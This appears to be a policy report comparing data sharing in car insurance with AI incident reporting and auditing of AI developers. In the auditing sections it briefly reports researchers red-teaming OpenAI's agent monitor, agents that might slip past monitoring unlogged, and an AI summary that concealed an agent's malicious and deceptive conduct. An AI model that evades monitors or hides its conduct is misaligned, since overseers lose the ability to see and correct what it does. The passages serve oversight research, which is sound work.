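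Prices fall for two reasons. Well-informed insurers lose their advantage and have to compete harder on price. Insurers' offers to any one driver also move closer together once they all use the same estimate, so a small price cut is more likely to win the customer. When only basic data is shared, each insurer still makes its own errors and the offers stay scattered, so only the first reason applies and the average premium falls by just 4.2 per cent.

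The bureau also removes the winner's curse by giving insurers a shared risk estimate that includes everyone's information. Without that estimate, an insurer that underestimates a driver's risk is likely to make the lowest offer and win the contract, so each insurer has to worry that it is winning the customers it has misjudged.

Average costs fall by €12 per contract, because risky drivers move to the insurers that process claims most efficiently. That is about 40 per cent of the saving possible if insurers knew everyone's true risk. Across all 31 million Italian contracts, the saving would be about €370m a year. But the estimate is for new customers in one province, and insurers know much more about people they have covered for years. Cosconati and colleagues accept that their results may overstate the benefits for the wider population.

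Although drivers gain on average, high-risk drivers lose €203 a year each because insurers can now recognise them, while low-risk drivers gain €374. The researchers note that high-risk drivers may be younger or live in poorer areas, which could make a bureau politically difficult even if it lowers the average price.

Insurers' average profit falls by 5.9 per cent, and those with the most precise estimates lose heavily. The two least precise insurers gain the most, and one of them nearly doubles its market share. Since the largest companies don't necessarily have the best information, a policy intended to increase competition could help some of them compete against smaller specialists.

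### Producing data and sharing it

The American and Italian results conflict less than they seem to. In both simulations, shared information leads insurers to compete harder for safe drivers. The researchers differ in what they allow to happen to the supply of information afterwards:

effect of a sharing rule = gain from wider use of existing data − value of the data that firms stop producing

Jin and Vasserman estimate both parts. Their data don't exist until a driver accepts the device, and the insurer decides how much to pay drivers to accept it. In the Italian model, the second part is zero by assumption, because insurers already have their information and keep producing it at the same quality whatever the bureau does.

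Cosconati and colleagues describe their model as static and leave long-term investment in better risk assessment to future research. They also warn that a bureau could weaken the incentive to innovate, because it takes away the advantage of technologically advanced insurers, including some smaller and newer ones. An insurer that spent money on a better pricing model would improve the shared estimate for all its competitors and gain no lead over them. The €85 figure is therefore best read as a short-run gain.

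The Italian estimates give some idea of how much investment the bureau could afford to lose. The standard deviation of an insurer's error, a measure of how far its estimates typically miss, ranges from about €1,050 at the most precise company to €1,640 at the least precise. When estimates are independent, pooling them makes the errors partly cancel out:

1/(pooled error)² = sum of 1/(each insurer's error)²

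For the eleven insurers, this gives a pooled error of about €370. If all eleven became as imprecise as the worst one is today, the pooled error would be about €490, still less than half the error of the best insurer working alone. On these assumptions, a bureau could remain useful even if its members put much less work into their own estimates.

The simulation assumes that insurers' errors are independent, which is doubtful because insurers all know a driver's age, car and official risk class. If those facts make someone look safer than they are, most insurers will make the same mistake, and averaging won't correct it. Pooling would then help less than it does in the simulation, and a decline in each insurer's own research would matter more. The simulation also assumes that insurers send the bureau their real estimates. A company with an unusually good model would have a reason to send a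 vague or distorted figure and keep its best estimate for its own pricing.

The sizes of the two results aren't comparable either, because the Italian bureau changes what every insurer knows about every new customer, while the American rule applies to scores for only 3 or 4 per cent of drivers. Neither team observed a market before and after compulsory sharing began, so both results depend on how well the models predict how companies and customers would behave under rules they have never faced.

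### Driving records and black boxes

Italy's national insurers' association, ANIA, wants its members to see more of each driver's official record. According to Cosconati and colleagues, it has asked for ten years of accident history instead of five, the cost of each claim, and whether anyone was injured in accidents where the driver was at fault.

Compulsory sharing would barely reduce the supply of these records, because insurers create them when they pay claims and would have to keep doing so. But drivers might pay for minor damage themselves to keep it off a record that other insurers could see for a decade.

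ANIA is asking for more facts, which each company could still interpret in its own way, so insurers with better analysts would keep much of their advantage. This may explain ANIA's support, even though the simulated bureau reduces insurers' average profit. The researchers suggest that the association may also have other aims, such as reducing fraud.

Some Italian insurers fit customers' cars with telematics devices, known as black boxes, and it is disputed whether drivers who change insurer should be able to take their recorded data with them. Without that data, careful drivers have to prove themselves again to the new insurer, which helps the old insurer keep its best customers. But if drivers can take the data, the insurer that paid for the device may lose those customers to a rival that didn't have to pay for it.

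The American programme is the closer comparison, because somebody has to install the device and persuade the driver to accept it. The Italian simulation doesn't show how much black boxes contribute to an insurer's precision, or how many insurers would stop fitting them if they had to share the data. Cosconati and colleagues use a single measure of precision for everything that makes an insurer well informed, from its algorithms to its sales agents' knowledge of local drivers. The effect of forced sharing probably depends on who pays for the device. An insurer that supplies it and discounts the premium has an investment to recover, so a period of exclusive use might be reasonable. If the driver bought the device or the carmaker built it in, the insurer would lose much less by sharing the data.

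## How far does the car-insurance evidence apply to AI developers?

The main difference is that a car insurer holds telematics scores about its customers, which it keeps from rival insurers, while an AI developer holds incident data about its own product. The developer is also the party that insurers might cover and regulators oversee, so its position is closer to the driver's than to the insurer's.

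| | Car telematics | AI incident data |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | One insurer | The developer and, in part, the deployer |
| Whose conduct they describe | The insurer's customers | Mainly the holder's own |
| Who lacks them | Rival insurers | Insurers, regulators, auditors and other developers |
| What the holder gains from secrecy | It can win and keep safe drivers | It avoids higher premiums, lawsuits, fines and bad publicity |
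| Who decides whether the data exist | The driver, by accepting a device | The developer, by keeping logs and reviewing them |

The simulated American and Italian sharing rules both moved information about drivers from some insurers to others, so neither matches a rule that makes AI developers hand over incident data. The nearest equivalent for cars would be a rule forcing every driver to accept the monitoring device, which neither team simulated.

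The voluntary programme is a better guide in one respect, because drivers could refuse to let the insurer judge them. Most refused, and those who accepted were safer on average. Something similar has happened with driverless cars. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a road-safety institute that American insurers set up, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. Waymo has a good record. The others don't volunteer their mileage, but that doesn't prove their records are bad, since a company with few miles has too little data for a convincing comparison.

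### Few developers and very large losses

Jin and Vasserman could measure the effect of monitoring because they had records of more than a million drivers. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, too few for an insurer to sort into statistical groups. But each developer runs its models a huge number of times, so an insurer with access to its records could estimate the rate of common failures far more precisely than it could estimate one driver's accident rate. The premiums are also large enough to pay for engineers to inspect a developer, while a car insurer has to rely on a cheap plug-in device. The small number of developers is therefore a reason to favor direct access over group averages. It also makes anonymity harder, because if three developers publish a combined total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

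The car evidence is less useful for pricing rare, extreme losses. Harsh braking is a good warning sign because insurers can check it against thousands of ordinary collisions. Near misses might also be warning signs for AI, but there have been too few catastrophes to establish which near misses come before one. Trout and colleagues add that when a single loss can far exceed everything else an insurer covers, selling more policies increases its exposure faster than its premium income. Better data alone can't solve that problem. Near-miss records would still help prevent accidents, because an engineer can fix a dangerous fault without knowing exactly how likely it is to cause harm.

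### Data that expire and faults that spread

A driver's score stays useful for years, since people's driving changes slowly. An AI developer may replace its product several times in a year. Driverless cars have the same problem, and Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk". Actuaries usually deal with a short record by blending it with the average for similar risks:

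estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × average, where Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the amount of use, and K is a constant that is larger when individual records are noisy and smaller when the risks really differ. Suppose K is one million payments. A new version of the bookkeeper's agent has made 250,000 payments and misdirected five in every 10,000, while similar agents average one in 10,000. Z is then 0.2, and the estimate is 1.8 errors per 10,000 payments. When the developer releases another version, w returns to zero unless the insurer has evidence that the two versions behave alike.

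Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. It gave the four cities' own records weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. Thin data may not be the only reason, because a weight can also be low when the cities resemble one another. Even so, an insurer that divides 116 million miles by city, software version and quarter has much less data for each combination.

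AI products change quickly, which also weakens the case for the patent-like period of exclusive use that Jin and Vasserman suggested. If a developer kept its incident data to itself for six months, outsiders might get an accurate picture of a product that few people still used. Because the data go out of date quickly, a developer gives up less long-term commercial advantage by sharing them early.

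Losses that hit many customers at once strengthen the case for sharing incident data. One driver's harsh braking reveals almost nothing about a stranger's car, but the bookkeeper's forty errors might expose a fault that affects a thousand other firms using the same model. The telematics simulations leave out this kind of warning. Insurers would also need to know which customers depend on which model, information that has no equivalent in a driving score. Most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another provider, according to Trout and colleagues. A backup limits the damage from an outage but helps less with a fault that nobody notices.

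Harm to third parties is another reason not to leave monitoring to the market. Car insurers pay for much of the harm their customers do to strangers, so they save money when monitoring prevents it. AI developers often don't pay for such harm. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no obvious way to trace the false homicide tip to Anthropic, let alone claim compensation. A developer that ignores harm to third parties will look for too few incidents, even if it doesn't have to share what it finds.

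### Cheap logs and costly findings

Some AI incident data already exist, like the information that Italian insurers would pool. Somebody has to pay to produce the rest, as with the American driving scores.

Usage counts resemble the Italian data. A developer already counts its customers' use of a model to bill them, and is very unlikely to stop because an insurer wants the total. Raw logs are also largely a by-product of running the service, but somebody has to find the failures in them. Agents often fail silently, so Trout and colleagues recommend software that detects anomalies. People or other models then have to work out what happened, which is expensive, as METR's investigation at OpenAI showed.

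Incident reports still need this work when the law requires companies to file them. IIHS researchers started with crash reports that companies had to file by law. They deleted hundreds of duplicates and excluded cases in which, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

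### How much a developer spends on looking

Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents a year that nobody notices at the time. Each incident the developer finds lets it fix a fault and saves it £60,000 in refunds and repeat failures. The repair also spares other people £100,000 of harm that the developer would never have paid for. If the developer has to share its findings, each one costs it £30,000 in compensation, higher premiums and business lost to rivals. The easiest incidents turn up first, so each extra million pounds finds fewer:

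| Spending on detection | Incidents found | Developer's net gain if it keeps the findings | Developer's net gain if it must share them | Net gain to everyone from the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £1m | 40 | £1.4m | £0.2m | £5.4m |
| £2m | 60 | £1.6m | −£0.2m | £7.6m |
| £3m | 70 | £1.2m | −£0.9m | £8.2m |
| £4m | 75 | £0.5m | −£1.75m | £8.0m |

The last column leaves out the £30,000 because that money moves from the developer to somebody else.

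If the developer keeps its findings, it spends £2m and finds 60 incidents. That is already less than the £3m that would be best for everyone. If it has to share, it spends £1m and finds 40. If sharing cost £40,000 per incident, the first million would bring in only £800,000 and the developer wouldn't look at all. In general, it spends more only while:

extra incidents found × (saving per incident − cost of sharing it) > extra spending

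The sharing rule can still be worthwhile even though it reduces searching, because outsiders now learn of 40 incidents instead of none. The repairs are worth £2.2m less in total, so the 40 reports would have to be worth at least £55,000 each, on average, to the people who receive them. A warning about a fault in a widely used model could easily be worth that much, but a report of a one-off slip probably wouldn't be. An insurer could also reverse the drop in searching by offering developers who search thoroughly a discount larger than the cost of sharing.

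A duty to monitor makes a developer look for incidents even when finding them would leave it worse off. If the law requires the developer to spend £3m on monitoring, the developer finds 70 incidents and has to share them all. But this leaves it £1.1m worse off than under the sharing rule alone, so it has a reason to limit that loss, perhaps by monitoring tasks in which little goes wrong. An inspector can easily check what the developer spent, but not what it missed. One solution is to plant known faults. If the monitoring catches 35 out of 50, it probably catches about 70 per cent of real faults of the same kind. Penalties for concealing incidents can't replace a duty to monitor, because they don't affect a developer that never looked for any.

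The American simulation may not show how large this effect would be for AI developers. A car insurer loses much of the profit from a good driving score when its rivals see the score, whereas a developer can still fix a fault after disclosing it. But disclosure could also expose the developer to lawsuits, a risk an insurer doesn't face when its customer drives badly. The size of the effect depends on how much a developer loses by disclosing faults, which the telematics studies weren't designed to measure.

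### Tesla as carmaker and insurer

Tesla offers a closer comparison because it makes the cars, writes the driving software and sells the insurance. Outside California, Tesla bases premiums partly on a monthly Safety Score, which it calculates using equipment already in the car. According to Electrek, Tesla claims that no other insurer knows more about Tesla's technology and owners.

Tesla's insurance business has had poor financial results. InsideEVs reports a loss ratio of 103.3 per cent for 2024, which means claims exceeded premiums. S&P Global reports a net loss of $182.7m in 2025, which Tesla blamed partly on higher claims than expected. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026), the gap between Tesla's loss ratio and the wider industry's stayed near 40 percentage points for three years.

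California complicates the comparison, because drivers there can see a Safety Score but it doesn't affect their premium. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla's Californian premiums rose from just over $100m in 2024 to $725m in 2025, more than half of its total. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence about the score's value. But in 2024, when California supplied only about a ninth of premiums, Tesla still paid out more than it took in.

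S&P Global reports that loss ratios at two Tesla insurers operating in other states fell sharply in 2025, from 98.6 to 66.7 per cent at one and from 105.1 to 76.4 per cent at the other. The insurers may have learned to use the data better or simply raised prices. A carmaker may also tolerate losses on insurance if cheap cover helps it to sell cars. The figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a company can hold exceptionally detailed data and still lose money as an insurer.

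Tesla also has a conflict of interest, because it profits when more people use the driving software that its insurance business scores. In April 2026 it announced that, on new policies in some states, every mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would score 100, InsuranceNewsNet reports. Those miles get a perfect score however the journey went, even though the human driver still has to supervise. Tesla does have some reason for caution, since it will have to pay the extra claims if the rule is too generous.

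An outside insurer that relies on the manufacturer's data can inherit the same problem. Lemonade cut its per-mile price by about 50 per cent for miles Teslas drive with the software on, after Tesla gave it access to vehicle data (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's finding that these miles are twice as safe as manual ones. Tesla's own insurance at the time offered at most 10 per cent off to drivers who used the software for more than half of their miles (Carrier Management, 2026). A Lemonade customer who used it for exactly half would save about 25 per cent on the per-mile charge. The two plans work differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that Lemonade's discount is too large. But drivers may use the software mainly where driving is easy, so an insurer would need to compare miles driven on similar roads and in similar conditions before halving its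 price.

### Waymo's claims and Swiss Re's benchmark

Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re shows what a willing company can produce. A study by Di Lillo and colleagues, announced by Waymo (2024), compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers. The human benchmark came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. A second benchmark covered only newer cars with driver-assistance features.

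Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. At the general benchmark's rates, human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance, so Waymo's figures were 88 and 92 per cent lower. Against the benchmark for newer cars, they were 86 and 90 per cent lower. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the 92 per cent reduction has a 95 per cent range of roughly 71 to 99 per cent from chance alone, but even the low end is a large improvement.

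Liability claims allow a fairer comparison between driverless cars and human drivers than crash reports do. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes by driverless cars, whereas people report only about half of their crashes. A liability claim requires somebody to ask for money, whether a person or a computer was driving. But the study was not independent, since Waymo describes it as an expansion of its own research.

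Using its own selection of crash reports, IIHS later found a smaller difference than the Swiss Re study did. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. Both results can be right, because IIHS counted crashes whoever was at fault, while the Swiss Re study used claims as a stand-in for crashes that were Waymo's fault.

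Waymo has since reported far more driving, with September 2026 figures of 271 million driverless miles and 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). But an insurer can't tell from a count of crashes what they cost. In July, the insurers' association NAMIC said its members still needed credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they could price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

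An AI developer could copy the Swiss Re design but would need a human benchmark. For the bookkeeper's agent, the benchmark would be how often human bookkeepers misdirect payments and how much those errors cost. Professional liability insurers may have some of this data in their claim files, but the files would omit every error that a firm corrected without making a claim.

### When a developer insures its customers

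A developer that sells insurance to deployers would hold data about its own model and about how each customer uses it. *Data Linkage Between Markets* (Herresthal, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2023), prompted by Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, is relevant to the customer data. It models a firm that sells a product, learns each buyer's risk from it and then competes with insurers that don't have this information.

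The uninformed insurers offer a cheap policy with partial cover and an expensive one with full cover. They have to limit the cheap policy, or risky customers would choose it too. The informed firm can recognise safe customers, so it offers them full cover and keeps the gain as profit. Each sale of the product is now worth more to the firm, which lowers its price to attract buyers:

product price = usual markup − (share of safe customers × insurance profit on each)

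If a developer earned £200 on insuring each safe customer, and half its customers were safe, it could cut the price of its AI model by up to £100. Customers would gain from the lower price, and risky ones could still buy the same insurance as before. Early evidence from Fitbit doesn't support the economic model's prediction that the firm would gain a larger share of the product market. Fitbit's share fell from 4.1 to 2.7 per cent in the first year after Google bought it, though Herresthal and colleagues consider it too early to judge.

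If the firm has to share what it learns, competition removes its profit from insurance. Safe customers get full cover at a fair price, but the firm no longer has a reason to cut the product's price, and it learns about fewer customers. Sharing helps customers overall when they see the competing products as close substitutes. This may be true of some uses of AI, since many companies already keep another provider's model as a backup.

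The model fits AI less well when the developer's own product causes the loss. A Fitbit doesn't cause its owner's heart disease, but a faulty AI update could misdirect payments at thousands of firms. As their insurer, the developer would face claims from all of them at once. It would also have to decide whether its AI or the customer's instructions were to blame, while holding most of the evidence. But it would be paying for losses that customers now bear, which could make it search harder for faults.

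Deployers may also know less about their risk than the insurer does. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) studies competing insurers that each know more about a customer's risk than she does, though imperfectly. It finds that the insurers can stay profitable while making identical offers, from which the customer learns nothing about her risk. An insurer that made a lower offer might not win the customer, because she could infer that she is safe and needs less cover. A bookkeeper that deploys an AI agent therefore couldn't count on competition between well-informed insurers to reveal how risky the agent is.

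A developer could instead share its data with one insurer. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes an agreement that covers insurance, claims handling and risk modelling, starting in Germany. The companies may publish joint research once they have operational data. Such a partnership can give a new market its first informed insurer. But if each leading AI developer chose a different partner, no insurer could compare the developers, and regulators would learn only what the partners decided to publish.

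### Which lessons transfer

American evidence suggests that drivers take more care while an insurer monitors them, and AI developers would probably do the same. They too have a reason to reduce incidents if their premiums depend on them and the insurer can check. But the size of the effect on drivers can't be used to estimate the effect on developers, because the drivers were volunteers and a device recorded their behaviour automatically. A developer, by contrast, can influence both how often its models fail and how many failures it records.

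The warning about forced sharing applies to findings that a developer has to pay for, and much less to usage counts. This is a reason for the law to require developers only to share the counts, but to pair any duty to share findings with a duty to search for them. The estimated gains and losses for American and Italian drivers have no useful equivalent in AI, because they come from competition between insurers over people who buy similar policies every year.

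No one has tested whether developers would search less. If reported incidents fell after a new reporting law, the cause could be safer models or weaker monitoring. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much each developer searched before and after the law, and what share of planted faults its monitoring caught.

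## What can an auditor establish with the access a developer grants?

An auditor working inside a developer could find out how hard the company searches for incidents and what share of them it misses. But the developer usually chooses which documents the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and what the auditor may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. What an auditor can establish also depends on whether it tests a model, reviews documents or inspects the incident log.

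### Three ways to check one claim

Suppose the developer of the bookkeeper's agent claims that it misdirects fewer than one payment in 10,000. An auditor could check this in three ways:

| Work | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on invoices with known answers | Whether this version meets the target on these invoices | How it does on customers' real invoices, and how the next version will do |
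| Read the developer's test reports and risk assessments | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claim | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Inspect logs of real payments, errors and repairs | The recorded error rate, and how staff dealt with the errors | Errors that nobody noticed |

An auditor can find weak reasoning by reading documents, even without seeing most of the underlying records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, which METR judged too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed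 with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model. The risk report also relied heavily on internal material that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Some reviews are based on even less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest, because readers never learn of the reviews a developer blocks.

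Auditors can also test the systems that produce the records. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the software OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests are especially useful for incident data because an agent that gets past the monitor may leave no entry in the incident log.

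### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on information the company supplies and mainly assesses one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on that information and examines the whole company, which may require access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. The last column of the table below extends the scheme to incident records.

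| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Likely use of incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Mostly limited to a particular system | Reports that the company selects |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Extends to risks across the company | Cases that the auditor selects, and interviews with staff who handled them |
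| AAL-3 | Broader, with fewer assumptions | Higher, but not yet achievable | The whole log, with checks for missing incidents |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception | The auditor can rule out deception that matters to the result; not yet achievable | Independent proof that nobody altered or withheld records |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, by which they mean systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, but even AAL-2 would not rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditor. Audits at these levels are better at catching honest mistakes and wishful thinking, such as the miscounted survey answer.

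The proposal covers errors that harm users or their property, so it would include the bookkeeper's misdirected payments. Because audit findings can go out of date, it also says that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review, with automated monitoring in between. An auditor therefore needs prompt notice of incidents, or it may leave a favourable finding in place after the facts have changed.

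### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a much deeper investigation. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. An auditor investigating incidents would face the same difficulty METR did, of judging a company from the company's own records.

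METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it saw includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

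METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

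The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Anthropic also partly controlled the scope. It could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny doesn't give a reason, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result. METR told readers about the change, as a financial auditor would normally have to if a client withdrew part of the accounts halfway through.

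### Two versions of the August report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

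Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public sentence was not false on the 1.97 measure, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt, which matters a good deal when the estimate is so close to the stated limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

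METR found this omission by comparing what Anthropic wrote internally with what it published. Nobody could have found it by testing a model or reading the public report. The same comparison would work for incidents, and could show, for example, why California's figure for OpenAI's losses of control was about three times the public one. Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information but, to its credit, evidently let METR publish the comparison.

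### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

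Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is serious because METR was investigating whether AI development might speed up beyond anyone's ability to control it, and a detailed account of how one company had sped up could help others do the same. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the details, and readers can't tell which of them accounts for a given redaction.

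The redactions probably hide less about the size of the acceleration than about its causes and future. METR's own range of about 1.3 to 3 isn't much narrower than the range in the published analysis. But Chan and Huamani report that METR saw no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic redacted the evidence on bottlenecks, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust. This is a bigger concern than it would be with a simple measurement because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledges, had several plausible interpretations.

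Anthropic's reason is weaker for most incident data. A count of misdirected payments, or a description of how staff handled them, would seldom help a rival train a better model. The reason is stronger for raw logs from a developer's own research, where an incident report might reveal how an unreleased model works or give attackers a method to copy.

### Twenty chosen cases and twenty random ones

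An auditor may learn very little from real incident records if the developer picks them. Suppose a developer's log contains 1,000 incidents, and in 150 of them staff failed to warn the affected customer. The developer claims it almost always warns customers and offers to show an auditor 20 cases.

If the developer chooses the 20 cases, all of them can be flawless, because staff handled 850 incidents properly. The auditor could see the same 20 if staff had failed in 980 incidents, so the cases establish only that at least 20 customers got a warning. This can happen even if the developer is honest, because it may pick the best-documented cases, and staff who keep good records probably also remember to warn people.

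If the auditor instead draws 20 cases at random from the complete log, it will find three failures on average. The probability that it finds none is:

(1 − 0.15)²⁰ ≈ 0.04

So there is only about a 4 per cent chance that a developer with this record would appear perfect. But even if the auditor found no failures in 20 random cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent in this log, the auditor would need about 260 random cases without a failure.

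Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare disaster. If one of 1,000 incidents was catastrophic, a random sample of 20 would include it only 2 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore read every incident that the developer has graded as severe and sample the rest at random, which could help reveal severe incidents that staff had graded as minor.

The developer must not be able to edit the log once it knows which cases the auditor wants. It can prove that it hasn't by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log before the auditor picks the case numbers. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole log, and it would change if anyone altered an entry.

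A fingerprint can't reveal incidents that never entered the log. To look for those, the auditor needs a separate record, as METR did when it used the agents' message board to check OpenAI's transcripts. An auditor might pick 20 customer complaints at random and search the log for each one. If five are missing, the best estimate is that the log omits a quarter of the incidents customers complain about, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. The check would also miss silent failures, which would appear in neither record.

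### Security, secrets and privacy

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors a complete log. Every copy is another target for thieves, and attackers do target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both events as near misses. METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames.

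An auditor can avoid creating another copy of the records by working on the developer's premises and machines. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. However, on-site work is slower, and an auditor that has to use the developer's software must trust it to display the records accurately.

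An audit can also expose customers' private information. The bookkeeper's logs contain its clients' invoices, and a chatbot's logs may contain medical questions or confessions. The auditor often doesn't need to read them. It could write a program that counts incidents per million payments at each level of severity, watch the developer run it on the log, and take away only the totals. Even totals can identify a customer. If the developer serves only one hospital, a count of one incident "in hospitals" reveals where it happened.

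Any mistakes in the log also carry over into the totals. If staff labelled a serious failure as a customer's error, the program will count it as one. An auditor who read a few hundred randomly chosen cases, with names removed, would catch many such mistakes and expose far fewer customers than by searching the whole log.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share directly. This is promising but risky. One of the AI summaries METR relied on at OpenAI obscured an agent's malicious and deceptive conduct. An auditor would want to check a random sample of summaries against the original records.

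These arrangements help the auditor see the evidence, but the public still has to rely on the auditor's word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this on the grounds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

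In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says auditors should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra argues that outsiders can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one if both publish only a verdict, and that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence about that risk, which other scientists can interpret for themselves.

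The public probably needs more evidence when a conclusion involves more judgement. If an auditor reports that a log contains 412 incidents and that a random sample found few errors in it, readers need to trust the auditor's honesty and competence but not its opinions. But experts with the same evidence can disagree about whether AI research is about to accelerate further, so an auditor's verdict on that question is much less useful without the supporting evidence.

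People who can see the unredacted report could also check it on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in the Anthropic report as a condition of getting any report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

### Who pays the auditor

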